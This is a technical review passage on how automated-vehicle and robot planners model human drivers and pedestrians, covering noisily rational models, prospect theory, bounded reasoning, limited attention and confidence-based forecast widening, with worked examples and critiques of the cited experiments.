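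A planner using this model might speed up beside a driver who is about to pull out, or hold back for an aggressive move that never comes. Siebinga and colleagues did not connect the model to a planner, so they couldn't say how often either error would happen.

The 40% figure is also specific to this replica, which kept the original planning horizon of five steps. Because the recordings have 25 frames per second, the modelled driver looked only a fifth of a second ahead, which is too short to plan overtaking a distant lorry. Each driver's weights also came from a single lane change, although Siebinga and colleagues doubted that more data would help much without different features. They recommended measures of risk based on time rather than distance.

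Huang and colleagues had already used such measures, with a five-second horizon, and their forecasts were much more lifelike. They had also ruled out every candidate path that led to a collision or left the road, so their modelled drivers could not fail as the replica did. That is reasonable for ordinary traffic, but it means the model could never forecast a driver who is about to crash.

### Irrational drivers or an incomplete reward

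German drivers who return to an empty right-hand lane gain nothing under the replica's reward, so the move counts as a mistake. The same goes for drivers who slow down to let somebody in or wait for a longer gap than they need. In each case, either the drivers are bad at getting what they want or the model leaves out something they want.

Sun and colleagues studied this question after noticing that planners of the Berkeley type were making cars aggressive. The cars cut people off and inched forward at intersections to go first. Sun and colleagues added a penalty for inconvenience to the other driver. In terms of cost, which is reward with its sign reversed, the car minimises:

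C = C_self + λ × max(0, C_D − C_alt)

C_self covers the car's own safety, speed and comfort. C_D is the cost to the other driver given what the car does, and C_alt is the driver's cost in some fairer alternative. λ sets how much courtesy counts. Because of the maximum, the car is penalized for making the driver worse off than in the alternative but not rewarded for making the driver better off.

The alternative could be a road without the automated car, a car that does everything possible to help, or a car that carries on as before. The choice matters when a human driver wants to turn right at a junction and an automated car is coming straight on from the left. If the alternative is carrying on as before, the car causes no inconvenience by going first, so it goes. With either of the other two alternatives, it slows down and lets the driver turn. In simulated lane changes, raising λ made the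 car leave a larger gap and sometimes merge behind the human driver instead of ahead.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether people drive this way themselves. They took 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 in California from NGSIM, fitted rewards with and without the courtesy term to 100 of them, and used those rewards to plan paths for the other 53. The paths planned with courtesy were much closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. Testing on separate lane changes matters because an extra term nearly always improves the fit to the data used for fitting.

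This suggests that the selfish reward was incomplete, and that some apparent irrationality was consideration for other people. But a driver who leaves more room may only be trying to avoid being hit from behind. Huang and colleagues' model separates these motives by using one feature for the risk from the vehicle behind and another for the speed that other drivers lose. Removing the second feature raised the average test error from 1.82 to 1.90 metres. Drivers do seem to consider others, but modelling this improves the average forecast in motorway traffic by only eight centimetres.

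If engineers keep adding terms to the reward, they can make any behaviour look optimal, even driving into a wall. A new term is therefore worth adding only if it improves forecasts of driving that they did not use to fit it. A reward inferred from people may also be a poor guide to how the car itself should behave. Sun and colleagues warn that it describes how people drive, which might not be what anyone wants an automated car to optimise.

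### Relying on a driver to yield

Even if most drivers give way, a merging car has to cope with those who don't. As with the left turn at the yellow light, the car should go only if a collision is very unlikely. If the car's reward for a collision is −1,000 in the merging example above, merging is better than waiting only when the driver's chance of failing to brake is below about 0.4%. The 2016 planner effectively sets that chance to zero.

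Sadigh's thesis acknowledges that some drivers are more aggressive than the fitted model and "would not actually brake" when the car merges in front of them, and that the same driver may behave differently when distracted by a phone. A planner that wrongly predicts that a driver will brake may cause a crash, whereas one that wrongly predicts she will hold her speed wastes some time.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that tests a driver to infer their reward. It starts with several possible rewards, such as one for an attentive driver and one for a distracted driver, and gives each a probability. The car might edge towards the next lane and watch how the driver reacts. The planner then multiplies each probability by how likely that reaction would be under the corresponding reward, and rescales the results to add up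 to one. Its own reward includes a bonus for actions that reduce its uncertainty and the usual penalty for collisions. In simulation and with human drivers, this method identified a driver's state more accurately than passive observation.

Suppose an attentive driver slows down for a nudge 90% of the time and a distracted driver 20% of the time. If the two are equally likely at the start and the driver slows, the probability that she is attentive rises to 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that she is distracted. If distracted drivers fail to brake for the merge itself, the car would need to see four such reactions in a row, each independent of the others, before the risk fell below 0.4%. A car on a short slip road may not have time for four nudges. The method also depends on the driver's actual reward being close to one on the list.

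Sadigh argues more broadly, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, that planning for a car's influence on human drivers makes the car more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. Human drivers already nudge into a lane to make others slow down, and an automated car influences people even if it treats them as mere disturbances. The simulator studies support the efficiency claim well, but they were too small to provide the evidence about rare failures that the safety claim needs.

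### The planner meets drivers in virtual reality

Researchers kept proposing planners of this type, but most tested them without human drivers, according to *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025). Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov adapted the Berkeley planner to more realistic vehicle dynamics and had it merge with 20 people in a virtual-reality simulator. The participants came in pairs and saw the road from the driver's seat. Each made 40 test drives at up to 80 km/h, sometimes on the motorway and sometimes on the slip road. They believed they were always meeting each other, but in half the drives the other vehicle was automated.

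There were 11 collisions in 400 trials with the automated car and 3 in 400 with another person. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. People did spend significantly longer looking at the automated car, and they generally reported feeling safe less often after merging with it.

The vehicles had different colours, and 13 of the 20 participants noticed that vehicles of some colours behaved differently. One complained that the green car, which was automated, "didn't know what he wanted to do". Most participants were students or researchers at Delft University of Technology. The experimenters also had to retune the planner's reward for the new setting, which may explain some of the awkward driving. Still, the planner assumes the driver can anticipate the car's next moves, and these drivers often couldn't.

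*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also used virtual reality, to study how drivers at intersections respond to an automated car whose behaviour depends on theirs. Such responses can differ sharply between people. Of the 13 drivers who noticed a difference in the Delft experiment, five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead of the automated car, and seven said they became more cautious. A planner that uses one fixed reward for all drivers would predict the same response from both groups.

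## The yellow-light experiment: systematic bias instead of random error

Engineers fitted the rewards in the merging experiments with the noisily rational model, which treats every mistake as a random slip. Kwon and colleagues tested that assumption by asking 30 people whether they would stop at a yellow light or risk accelerating. Most chose to stop even when accelerating was better on average, which the noisily rational model cannot reproduce. A model from behavioural economics, in which people misjudge odds and payoffs in consistent ways, matched their choices better.

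### Why changing θ doesn't help

When an action can have several outcomes, the noisily rational model uses its expected reward: each outcome's reward times its probability, added up. For two actions a and b, dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum at the bottom of the formula:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(θ × (R(a) − R(b)))

If a is the better action, R(a) − R(b) is positive. Since θ is never negative, the ratio can't fall below 1.

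A negative θ would make the worse action more likely, but it would also mean that people choose an action more often as it gets worse, which they don't. When Kwon and colleagues made one option far better than the other, participants picked the better one in 93% of trials. They tended to pick the worse one when the two expected rewards were close. A useful model therefore has to predict the better choice when the difference is large and the worse choice in some cases where it is small.

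### Thirty drivers and a $500 ticket

Kwon and colleagues recruited the participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running the red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a late-return fine. If the participant accelerated, the light had a 5% chance of turning red in some questions and a 95% chance in others.

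The expected cost of accelerating is $25 at 5% and $475 at 95%. The late fine must have been between those amounts for accelerating to be better in the first case and stopping in the second.

The experimenters also varied what participants knew. Some questions gave no odds, some stated them, and some described what happened to earlier drivers, such as that the light turned red for 19 of the 380 cars that accelerated. Participants first answered with an eight-second limit and then with no limit.

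A majority of participants stopped in every condition. In a 2021 version of the paper, Kwon and colleagues reported that between 55% and 80% stopped, depending on the condition, in the eight conditions where participants had some information about the odds. The lower figures are weak evidence of a bias. For example, 57% of 30 people is 17, and 30 coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. A share of 80% would be very unusual by chance.

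Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the answers and measured how far each model's forecast was from the real split. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the forecast Q matches the real distribution P exactly:

D = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

The scores are logarithms of D, so lower numbers are better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. These correspond to divergences of about 0.003 and 0.037, so the noisily rational model's typical divergence was about eleven times as large. The difference came from the 5% questions. At 95%, where most people made the better choice, the two models did about equally well (p = 0.67).

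The reported significance of the overall difference (p < 0.001) is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 30 people took part, but the test has 239 degrees of freedom, which matches eight conditions times 30 randomly sampled sets of model parameters, minus one. The sample size therefore seems to come from computer-generated samples, and the experimenters could have generated as many as they liked. The risk-aware model also has six adjustable parameters, while the noisy model has one, so it can more easily fit any set of answers. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the risk-aware model could overfit when data are scarce.

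Participants may also have had reasons to stop that the experimenters left out. Someone who imagines a red light may think about hitting another car as well as getting a ticket. In that case, stopping was sensible and the assumed reward was incomplete, as it was for the German drivers who return to an empty right-hand lane.

For a car waiting to turn left, the dangerous driver is one who speeds up to beat the light when stopping would be better. Kwon and colleagues only simulated such drivers. They made up groups in which different shares of drivers accelerated despite a 95% chance of red, then fitted both models to each group. Only the risk-aware model could match the groups in which most drivers accelerated. The simulation shows that the model can describe such drivers, but it isn't evidence of how common they are.

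The better forecast also might not have changed what the car did. In the earlier left-turn example, the car turned only if the chance of racing was below about 0.1%. Between 20% and 45% of participants accelerated in those eight conditions, and the noisy model always gives the better action at least an even chance. The car waits at the 5% light under either model. The choice of model would matter more if engineers had set θ high after watching people make easy decisions, because the car might then treat a gambling driver as almost certain to stop.

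### How cumulative prospect theory changes payoffs and odds

The risk-aware model uses cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman developed from an earlier version (*Advances in Prospect Theory*, 1992). Like the standard account, the theory multiplies payoffs by probabilities and adds up the results, but it first transforms both the payoffs and the probabilities.

People judge a payoff R as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as what they have now. Its perceived value is:

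v(R) = R^α for gains, and v(R) = −λ × (−R)^β for losses

When α and β are below 1, each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. In an example from Stanford AI Lab, the difference between $1 million and $1.01 million seems smaller than the difference between $1 and $10,001. When λ is above 1, people are loss-averse. With the common textbook value of 2.25, a loss counts more than twice as much as a gain of the same size.

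The theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight. For gains, the weight is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. With the textbook value of 0.61, a 5% chance gets a weight of 13% and a 95% chance gets 79%, so people overweight unlikely outcomes and underweight likely ones. Losses use the same formula with a separate parameter, δ, whose textbook value is 0.69.

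The theory is "cumulative" because an outcome's weight depends on its rank. Among gains, the best outcome gets w(p₁), the second best gets w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), and so on. The same rule works for any number of outcomes. Kwon and colleagues replaced the expected reward in the noisily rational formula with the resulting score. Their modelled person still makes random errors, but is most likely to choose the action that seems best to them.

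At the yellow light, a driver compares a certain late fine with a chance of losing $500. Both are losses, so the loss-aversion parameter λ cancels out. When the chance of red is 5%, a driver with the textbook values prefers to stop if the late fine is below about $41. A driver who minimised the expected cost would stop only if it were below $25. With a late fine of $30, for example, the theory would predict the excess caution in the survey.

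At 95% the bias reverses. The same driver would accelerate to avoid any certain fine above about $416, even though accelerating costs $475 on average. *Advances in Prospect Theory* reports that people tend to avoid risk when a loss is unlikely and seek it when a loss is likely, and that the reverse holds for gains. The theory therefore suggests that dangerous drivers are to be found among people who expect to lose nearly as much by stopping as by going. Most of Kwon and colleagues' participants still stopped at 95%, which is what the theory predicts if the late fine was well below $416.

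### Two towers of cups

In a second task, with no traffic laws or risk of a crash, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into one of two towers. The stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. The unstable tower earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, earning nothing. On average, the unstable tower was worth 21 points, one more than the stable one.

Kwon and colleagues showed 50 people videos of both towers and asked which they would build, and 84% chose the stable one. The table compares three ways of scoring the choice.

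| Method | Unstable tower | Stable tower | Predicted favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points | 21 | 20 | Unstable |
| Prospect theory, α = 0.88, γ = 0.61 | 15.7 | 14.0 | Unstable |
| Prospect theory, α = 0.7, γ = 0.61 | 6.8 | 8.1 | Stable |

With the textbook values in the middle row, 105 points have a perceived value of 105^0.88, or about 60. The 20% chance of getting them has a weight of 0.26, so the gamble has a value of 15.7. The certain 20 points have a value of 20^0.88, or 14.0. The textbook version of the theory therefore predicts that people will take the gamble, the opposite of what most people chose, because it overweights the small chance of success.

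Lowering α to 0.7 makes 105 points seem only 3.2 times as valuable as 20, instead of 4.3 times, so the stable tower becomes the preferred choice. If γ stays at 0.61, the preference switches when α is about 0.81. With its textbook values, prospect theory would have done no better here than expected points. The improvement depends on fitting the parameters to the people and the task.

A single choice can't determine those parameters. The model predicts that 84% of people choose the stable tower whether α = 0.7 and θ = 1.22 or α = 0.5 and θ = 0.92. But if the prize for the unstable tower rises to 200 points, the first version predicts that only 5% still choose the stable tower, and the second predicts 67%. An engineer would have to watch people face several gambles to find out which version was right.

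The log divergence online was −8.7 for the risk-aware model and −1.3 for the noisy one. Predicting an even split when the real one was 84% to 16% gives about −1.4, so the noisy model came about as close as its formula allows. Still, "irrational" seems a strong word for these participants, who gave up one point on average to avoid an 80% chance of getting nothing.

Ten people from Stanford University then built towers with a real robot. After ten practice rounds, each person built one tower with the robot using the noisy model and one with it using the risk-aware model. People chose the stable tower in 75% of these trials. The noisy model predicted that they would build the unstable one, so the robot often reached for the cup they wanted. With the risk-aware model, the person and robot finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance (p < 0.05 for both). The sample is small,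 but this is the only part of the study in which the forecasts controlled a real robot.

In the fairest test of the model, Kwon and colleagues fitted its parameters to each of 17 people in one maze game and predicted their moves in another. The risk-aware model did better overall (p < 0.05). In one choice, 12 of the 17 took a 5% chance of 25 points, worth 1.25 on average, instead of a certain 2 points. In another, 15 took a route worth about 0.9 points instead of one worth 1.1 on average, which gave 1.6 points but had a 5% chance of losing 8.4.

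At least ten people must have gambled in the first choice and played safe in the second. The textbook values predict both majorities because they give a 5% chance too much weight each time. The first choice is evidence that real people take bad gambles, although these people were playing for points, not driving towards a junction.

### From stated odds to real traffic

The participants in Kwon and colleagues' yellow-light experiment answered a survey. They made one decision at a time, and most questions gave some information about the odds. The researchers note that a robot using the model must know the rewards and probabilities that the person faces. A car at a junction doesn't know how much being late would matter to the oncoming driver, or how likely she thinks she is to make the light. Even the eight-second limit was longer than a typical yellow light, which lasts three to six seconds.

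Experience might also reverse the bias. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* applies prospect theory to drivers who give too much weight to a small chance of a catastrophic collision. But *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) lists giving too little weight to rare events among the mechanisms in driver models. Both could be right in different settings. Drivers may worry about a 5% chance of a ticket when they read about it, but ignore it after racing fifty yellow lights without getting one. If so, the survey understates how often experienced drivers race.

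Recorded traffic provides a partial check. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, fitted prospect theory to drivers merging at a roundabout. A driver can yield, which always works, or try to pass, which works only if the other driver gives way. The researchers first inferred a reward from stretches of driving without such a decision, then found the α and γ that best explained who passed and who yielded. They treated every payoff as a gain, so loss aversion did not apply.

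The resulting model predicted decisions better than a rule based on time to collision, and about as well as a neural network trained on much more data. Needing less data makes it useful for unusual manoeuvres with few recordings. But its predictions also depend on the probability that the other driver yields, which the experimenters calculated with a fixed formula. If one driver would arrive a second before the other, the formula gives a 73% chance that the later driver yields. An error in that formula could look like a bias in the driver, because the fitted γ changes the same probability.

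The traffic review also describes risk allostasis, a theory that does not involve rewards. In this theory, drivers keep adjusting their behaviour so that the risk they feel stays near a personal target. A driver who felt safer after a road was widened would speed up, regardless of the chance of a ticket.

### Drivers who reason only so far about each other

Prospect theory describes one person facing given odds. When two drivers meet at a merge, the odds for each depend on what the other decides, and both may be trying to predict the other's decision. Researchers often describe people by how many steps of this reasoning they take. A level-0 driver treats other cars as objects that won't respond. A level-1 driver assumes everyone else is level 0, a level-2 driver assumes everyone else is level 1, and so on.

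*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) inferred these levels from real driving. It used 30 forced merges from a public dataset to fit the model and 15 to test it. The method starts with the same probability for each level. Every half second, it raises the probability of the levels that best explain what the driver just did. It fits the drivers' rewards at the same time.

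Their model correctly predicted 93% of the decisions to yield or not. A model in which everyone was level 1 got 73%. A third model fixed one driver as leader and the other as follower, much like the Berkeley merging planner, and got 60%. With only 15 test merges, the gap between the first two models is about three merges.

The assumed depth of reasoning also changed the inferred rewards. Using their method, Tian and colleagues found that drivers with the right of way cared mainly about progress and comfort, and left safety largely to the merging driver. When they instead assumed that everyone was level 1, both drivers seemed to care mostly about safety and comfort. A planner using the level-1 rewards would overestimate how accommodating the driver with the right of way is.

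*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) compared 25 models of driver behaviour at a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. A drone filmed 3,649 vehicles, which provided 43,765 decision points. In every model, a driver first picks a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then a trajectory. Some modelled drivers consider only their own best or worst case. Others respond to drivers of this first type. A third group starts from a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no driver could do better by changing only their own choice.

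The equilibrium models add quantal errors, which are the random errors of the noisily rational model applied to drivers who anticipate each other. The equilibrium manoeuvre is always the most likely one in these models, so they can't capture a bias like the one in the cup task.

The equilibrium models fitted best overall, provided the modelled drivers also considered the most extreme trajectories that others might take. When they considered only one typical trajectory for each vehicle, the equilibrium model predicted unseen decisions worse than any other model. A car without the computing power to consider several trajectories would therefore do better with a simpler model of other drivers.

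The traffic situation affected θ more than the choice of model did. In one of the two best-fitting models, θ averaged 28 for drivers preparing to turn left and 386 for drivers making a right turn. All 25 models gave values between about 12 and 28 for drivers preparing to turn left. An engineer who fitted a single θ to the whole intersection would probably overestimate how reliably people behave before a left turn, when they may have to judge gaps in oncoming traffic.

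Sarkar and Czarnecki set the reward by hand, giving half the weight to respecting pedestrians' right of way. They point out that a choice counts as an error only relative to the assumed reward, so a low θ may be partly due to a reward that fits left turns poorly.

Tian and colleagues argue that people rarely reach an equilibrium in real life, but an equilibrium model with errors fitted best in Waterloo. The two studies don't settle the disagreement, because Tian and colleagues did not test an equilibrium model on the merges, and Sarkar and Czarnecki did not test drivers above level 1.

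### Short horizons and overlooked objects

Drivers can also act suboptimally because they plan only a few seconds ahead. Ozkan and Ma (2022), in *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*, had one person follow another vehicle in a simulator through nine scenarios, 30 times each. They divided the driving into 12-second segments and fitted a reward function to each one, assuming in turn that the driver planned two, three or four seconds ahead. They kept the horizon that fitted best.

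The best horizon varied between scenarios, which Ozkan and Ma take as a sign that drivers' mental resources change over time. On runs held back for testing, the model's speed was off by about 1.28 metres per second. But Ozkan and Ma don't report the error for a model with a fixed horizon, so it is unclear whether the changing horizon improved the forecasts. The results also come from a single driver, and a missing term in the reward might make one horizon fit better than another.

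Limited attention is harder to infer. Banerjee and colleagues call their method for doing so attention-aware inverse planning. Their modelled driver picks a set of objects C to attend to, then plans as if nothing else were there:

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + b × n(C))

V(C) is the reward the driver actually earns with that plan, and |C| is the number of objects in the set, so each object the driver attends to subtracts 1 from the reward. For a bias about ice, n(C) is the number of ice patches in the set and b is the strength of the bias. Suppose noticing one ice patch improves the expected reward by 3. A driver with no bias then notices it with probability e² / (1 + e²), or 88%. With b = −4, the probability falls to 12%.

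To infer the bias b from a path, the method calculates how likely the path would be for each set of objects the driver might have attended to. It then searches for the value of b that makes the observed path most probable overall.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain the same driving without modeling attention. They simulated 100 drives by someone who tended to overlook ice, and let the ordinary method add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust how randomly the driver acted. Even the best fit was poor. The simulated driver had used two ice patches about equally, but the fitted driver used the first, mostly avoided the second, and sometimes missed the goal. They chose this single scenario to show the problem, so the result can't be used to estimate how often it arises.

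The next test used ten scenes from Waymo's public dataset, with 215 simulated drivers who each attended to one other vehicle at a time. In a motorway scene, a driver who watched the car ahead went round it, while one who watched only a car behind headed straight for the goal and crashed. The method used about 12 minutes of driving from each driver to recover their biases, such as a tendency to watch vehicles that were closing in. An automated car may see a given driver for only a few seconds, so it would have to start from what is typical of drivers.

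None of these tests involved human drivers. Banerjee and colleagues generated the driving with the same model they used to interpret it, so the method hasn't been tested on people whose attention works differently. They also chose what each driver would attend to at the start of a drive and kept it fixed, just as Tian and colleagues fixed each driver's level of reasoning for a whole merge. According to *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, such fixed settings can produce wrong forecasts when a driver suddenly notices a hazard.

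## The walking experiments: lowering confidence when a person looks irrational

Models of bias, short foresight and overlooked objects each correct one known fault in the noisily rational model. A robot also needs protection when someone departs from the model for a reason no engineer anticipated. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple form of this protection in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Their software compares its forecast with what the person does next and, if the two match poorly, widens its later forecasts. They tested this on recordings of people walking, using a simulated quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) as the robot rather than a car.

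### Forecasting a walk from its destination

The method builds on earlier work by Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), who assumed in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* that people walk efficiently towards places they intend to reach. Their software learns from recorded walks how strongly people avoid different features of their surroundings, so its forecasts can still work after someone moves the furniture, or in another building.

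A companion paper, *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues, 2009), gives the probability of a single step a:

P(a) = exp(−c(a) − J(a)) / Σ exp(−c(a′) − J(a′))

Here c(a) is the cost of the step, and J(a) is the lowest possible cost of the rest of the journey. This is the noisily rational formula with costs in place of rewards and θ absorbed into the costs.

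Suppose a woman stands halfway between two doors. A step towards the left door leaves her 9 steps from it, a step sideways leaves her 10, and a step away leaves her 11. If she wants the left door, she steps towards it with probability 67%, sideways with 24% and away with 9%.

The software starts with a probability for each door she might want. According to a survey, *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), Ziebart and colleagues calculated these starting probabilities from earlier walks. If past visitors used the doors equally often, one step to the left raises the probability of the left door from 50% to 88%. The forecast then weights the likely paths to each door by that door's probability. Rehder and Kloeden applied the same approach to pedestrians near roads.

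A pedestrian's early path can be misleading evidence of their destination. *Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections* (2018) describes a pedestrian whose path to one goal at first runs close to the ideal path to another. A model that assumes perfectly efficient walking then assigns far too high a probability to the wrong goal. Allowing for random error helps, but not if the real destination is missing from the model's list of possible goals.

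### Three moves in the wrong direction

A person who walks to a door that the model doesn't list as a goal, or around a spill that the sensors missed, looks irrational under the model. Fisac and colleagues treat a low rationality coefficient θ as a sign that the model explains this person's behavior poorly, and they call the coefficient "model confidence". A low θ is usually taken to mean that the person makes bad choices.

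Their software keeps a probability, or belief, b(θ) for each of about ten values of θ. After each observed movement u, it updates them with Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) = P(u | θ) × b(θ) / Σ P(u | θ′) × b(θ′)

Suppose θ can only be 2 or 0, and a person can move towards a supposed goal (reward 1) or away from it (reward 0). She moves away 12% of the time if θ = 2 and 50% of the time if θ = 0. The software initially assigns a 90% probability to θ = 2. If she moves away once, that probability falls to 0.9 × 0.12 / (0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 68%.

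| Moves away so far | Belief in θ = 2 | Forecast chance that the next move is away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 16% |
| 1 | 68% | 24% |
| 2 | 34% | 37% |
| 3 | 11% | 46% |

Confidence returns more slowly than it falls, because a move towards the goal is fairly likely under both values of θ. After those three moves, she would have to make eight moves towards the goal to bring the belief back to 90%.

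A long record of predictable walking would also make the software slow to detect a change. If she first made 20 moves towards the goal, she would have to make ten moves away from it before the belief in θ = 2 fell below half. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by moving the beliefs slightly back towards equality between observations, so that older evidence counts for less.

In this example, the forecast chance of another move away can never exceed 50%, however long she keeps going, whereas an onlooker would soon expect her to carry on. The update widens the forecast but doesn't move it to the right place. The wider forecast still gives the planner a reason to leave more room in the meantime. Fisac and colleagues suggest that the software could also use falling confidence to decide when to refit the rest of the model.

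If the software is given a list of possible goals, it can update its probabilities for θ and the goal together. When a person turns from one listed door to another, the software then mainly changes its prediction of which door she is heading for. Confidence stays low only if none of the listed doors explains her path.

### From a wider forecast to a 1% limit

The software forecasts several seconds ahead by applying the step probabilities repeatedly, which gives the probability that the person will be at each spot on the floor at each moment. The likely spots form a narrow band leading to the goal when θ is high and spread out in every direction when θ is low.

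The planner rejects any path on which the chance of a collision exceeds 1% at any moment. It counts a collision if the quadcopter enters a square 0.3 metres wide around the person, at any height. The planner enlarges this square by the furthest the quadcopter could drift from its planned path, for example in wind. This margin is calculated for the worst case, so it is large enough as long as the wind stays within the assumed bounds. The 1% limit has no similar guarantee, because the estimated chance of a collision is only as accurate as the forecast of the person's movement.

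The limit also applies to each moment separately. A path with a 0.9% chance of collision at each of ten moments would pass, although its overall chance of collision could be anywhere from 0.9% to 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, but argue that constant replanning makes up for it because the robot can abandon a path when the risk rises. That is reasonable for a slow drone, but a car may be too close to stop by the time the risk rises.

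### Sixteen walkers and a simulated quadcopter

Sixteen people each walked through three set-ups while a motion-capture system recorded their positions, which gave 48 paths. Fisac and colleagues then replayed each path while the simulated quadcopter flew to a target through the same space. They compared their method with fixing θ at 0.05, which treats the person as almost random, and at 10, which treats her as almost perfectly rational.

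In the first set-up, people walked straight to a goal that the software knew, and all three methods did about equally well. In the second, people had to avoid a coffee spill that the software didn't know about. When the software updated its confidence, the quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance. With either fixed setting, it came closer to people and took longer to reach its target. In the third, people visited two goals that the software knew and then one that it didn't. The quadcopter kept similar distances with all three methods, but it arrived several seconds sooner with updated confidence.

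The quadcopter flew closer to people when θ was fixed at 0.05, which is odd because that setting should make it cautious. One possible reason is that a very wide forecast leaves little probability at any one spot. The flying area was 3.66 by 3.66 metres. If the forecast spread evenly over all of it, the chance of finding the person in a given 0.3-metre square would be about 0.7%, which is below the 1% limit. This calculation is rough because the margin for drift enlarges the square, but it shows that a planner with this kind of limit can become less cautious when its forecast is too vague.

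The recorded walkers could not react to the simulated quadcopter, and the model also assumes people don't react. Fisac and colleagues flew a real quadcopter around a person too, but only as a demonstration. The planner moved the quadcopter at up to 0.25 metres per second in each direction, while people walked at about 1 metre per second. A car at 50 km/h is more than fifty times as fast as that quadcopter and takes far longer to stop.

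### Applying the update to a neural predictor

Nakamura and Bansal applied the method to driving in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022). They used Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts a driver's steering and acceleration from a map and the recent movements of nearby vehicles. The network has no θ, so they divided the variance of its forecast by a confidence number between 0.03 and 1. A confidence of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, while 0.03 makes its standard deviation nearly six times as large. A Bayesian update lowers the number when a driver does something the network had given a low probability.

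The software then finds all the positions the other vehicle could reach in the next three seconds under a range of likely controls. Computing these positions from scratch after every update would take too long, so Nakamura and Bansal trained another neural network in advance to supply them for any range of controls.

They tried this on two scenes from nuScenes, with a simulated automated car approaching an intersection at 21 metres per second (about 76 km/h). The car braked if its path crossed the other vehicle's possible positions.

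| Scene | With confidence updates | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Driver makes a U-turn from the right-hand lane | Detected the danger 47 m before the stop line and stopped in time | Detected it 5.3 m before the line and crashed |
| Driver runs a stop sign | Detected the danger 37.3 m before the stop line and stopped in time | Detected it 5.8 m before the line and crashed |

The second scene shows how extra information can mislead a learned predictor. The other vehicles around the driver stayed behind the stop line, so the network predicted that the driver would stay there too.

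Nakamura and Bansal chose two scenes in which the original predictor failed. They don't report how often the wider forecasts would stop a car needlessly in ordinary traffic, so we can't tell from the results whether the trade-off is worthwhile. A sharp enough swerve could also fall outside even the widest forecast. With the published settings, the range of controls covers only the middle 7% of the network's original distribution at full confidence, and about 39% of it at the lowest confidence.

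### Mixing learned and planned paths at a roundabout

Hu and colleagues built a roundabout predictor that also compares a driver's behaviour with a rational model, but it has a learned model to fall back on. They trained the learned model on interactions between a car entering a roundabout and a car already on it. It uses one second of movement to forecast the next.

The learned model did well in ordinary test cases, with an average error of 0.7 metres after one second for the car on the roundabout. Hu and colleagues then gave it four artificial cases that differed only in the entering car's speed. At the two middle speeds, most or all of the model's forecasts ended in a collision, although either driver could have avoided it by braking in time.

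To correct such forecasts, the software adds copies of the best path according to the planning model. It then gives low-cost paths more weight and draws its final forecasts from the mixture. The number of copies is supposed to depend on which model has predicted the driver better so far. Let P_s be the probability given to the learned samples and P_opt the probability given to the planned path, with the two adding up to one. The published rule for the number of planned paths is:

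N_opt = r × N_s, where r = P_s / P_opt

N_s is the number of learned samples. Suppose N_s is 100 and the learned model has fitted the driver much better, so P_s is 0.8 and P_opt is 0.2. Then r is 4, and the software adds 400 planned paths. The planned paths make up 80% of the mixture even though they fitted worse. If a driver behaved as recklessly as the learned model predicted, the forecast would therefore shift towards sensible driving.

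The ratio therefore seems to be inverted. With r = P_opt / P_s, the software would add 25 planned paths, which would make up 20% of the mixture, equal to P_opt. This is probably a mistake in the formula, since Hu and colleagues also describe r as the ratio of planned paths to learned ones. It doesn't affect their results, because they set r by hand and did not demonstrate the automatic update.

In the scene Hu and colleagues tested, 70% of the learned model's forecasts ended in a collision. Adding planned paths cut this to 30%, which they regard as a useful warning, with sensible driving still the more likely forecast. But they don't compare the 30% with how often drivers crash in such a situation. As the ratio r rose past 1, the share of forecast collisions approached zero, so setting r too high could remove the warning.

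### Sudden moves and crowded rooms

A system that lowers its confidence after surprising behaviour has to detect the behaviour first. In the stop-sign scene, the simulated car had to brake at 5.9 m/s² to stop at the line. The recording has one frame every half second, and the car travels 10.5 metres between frames. If the warning had come one frame later, the car would have had to brake at about 8.2 m/s², which is above the 7 m/s² emergency threshold in Uber's software.

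Pedestrians can leave a car even less time to react. Someone who has walked steadily along the pavement fits the model well, so confidence in it may be highest just before she turns into the road. If she is one metre from the car's path and walks at 1.5 metres per second, she reaches it in two-thirds of a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres in that time, far less than its stopping distance.

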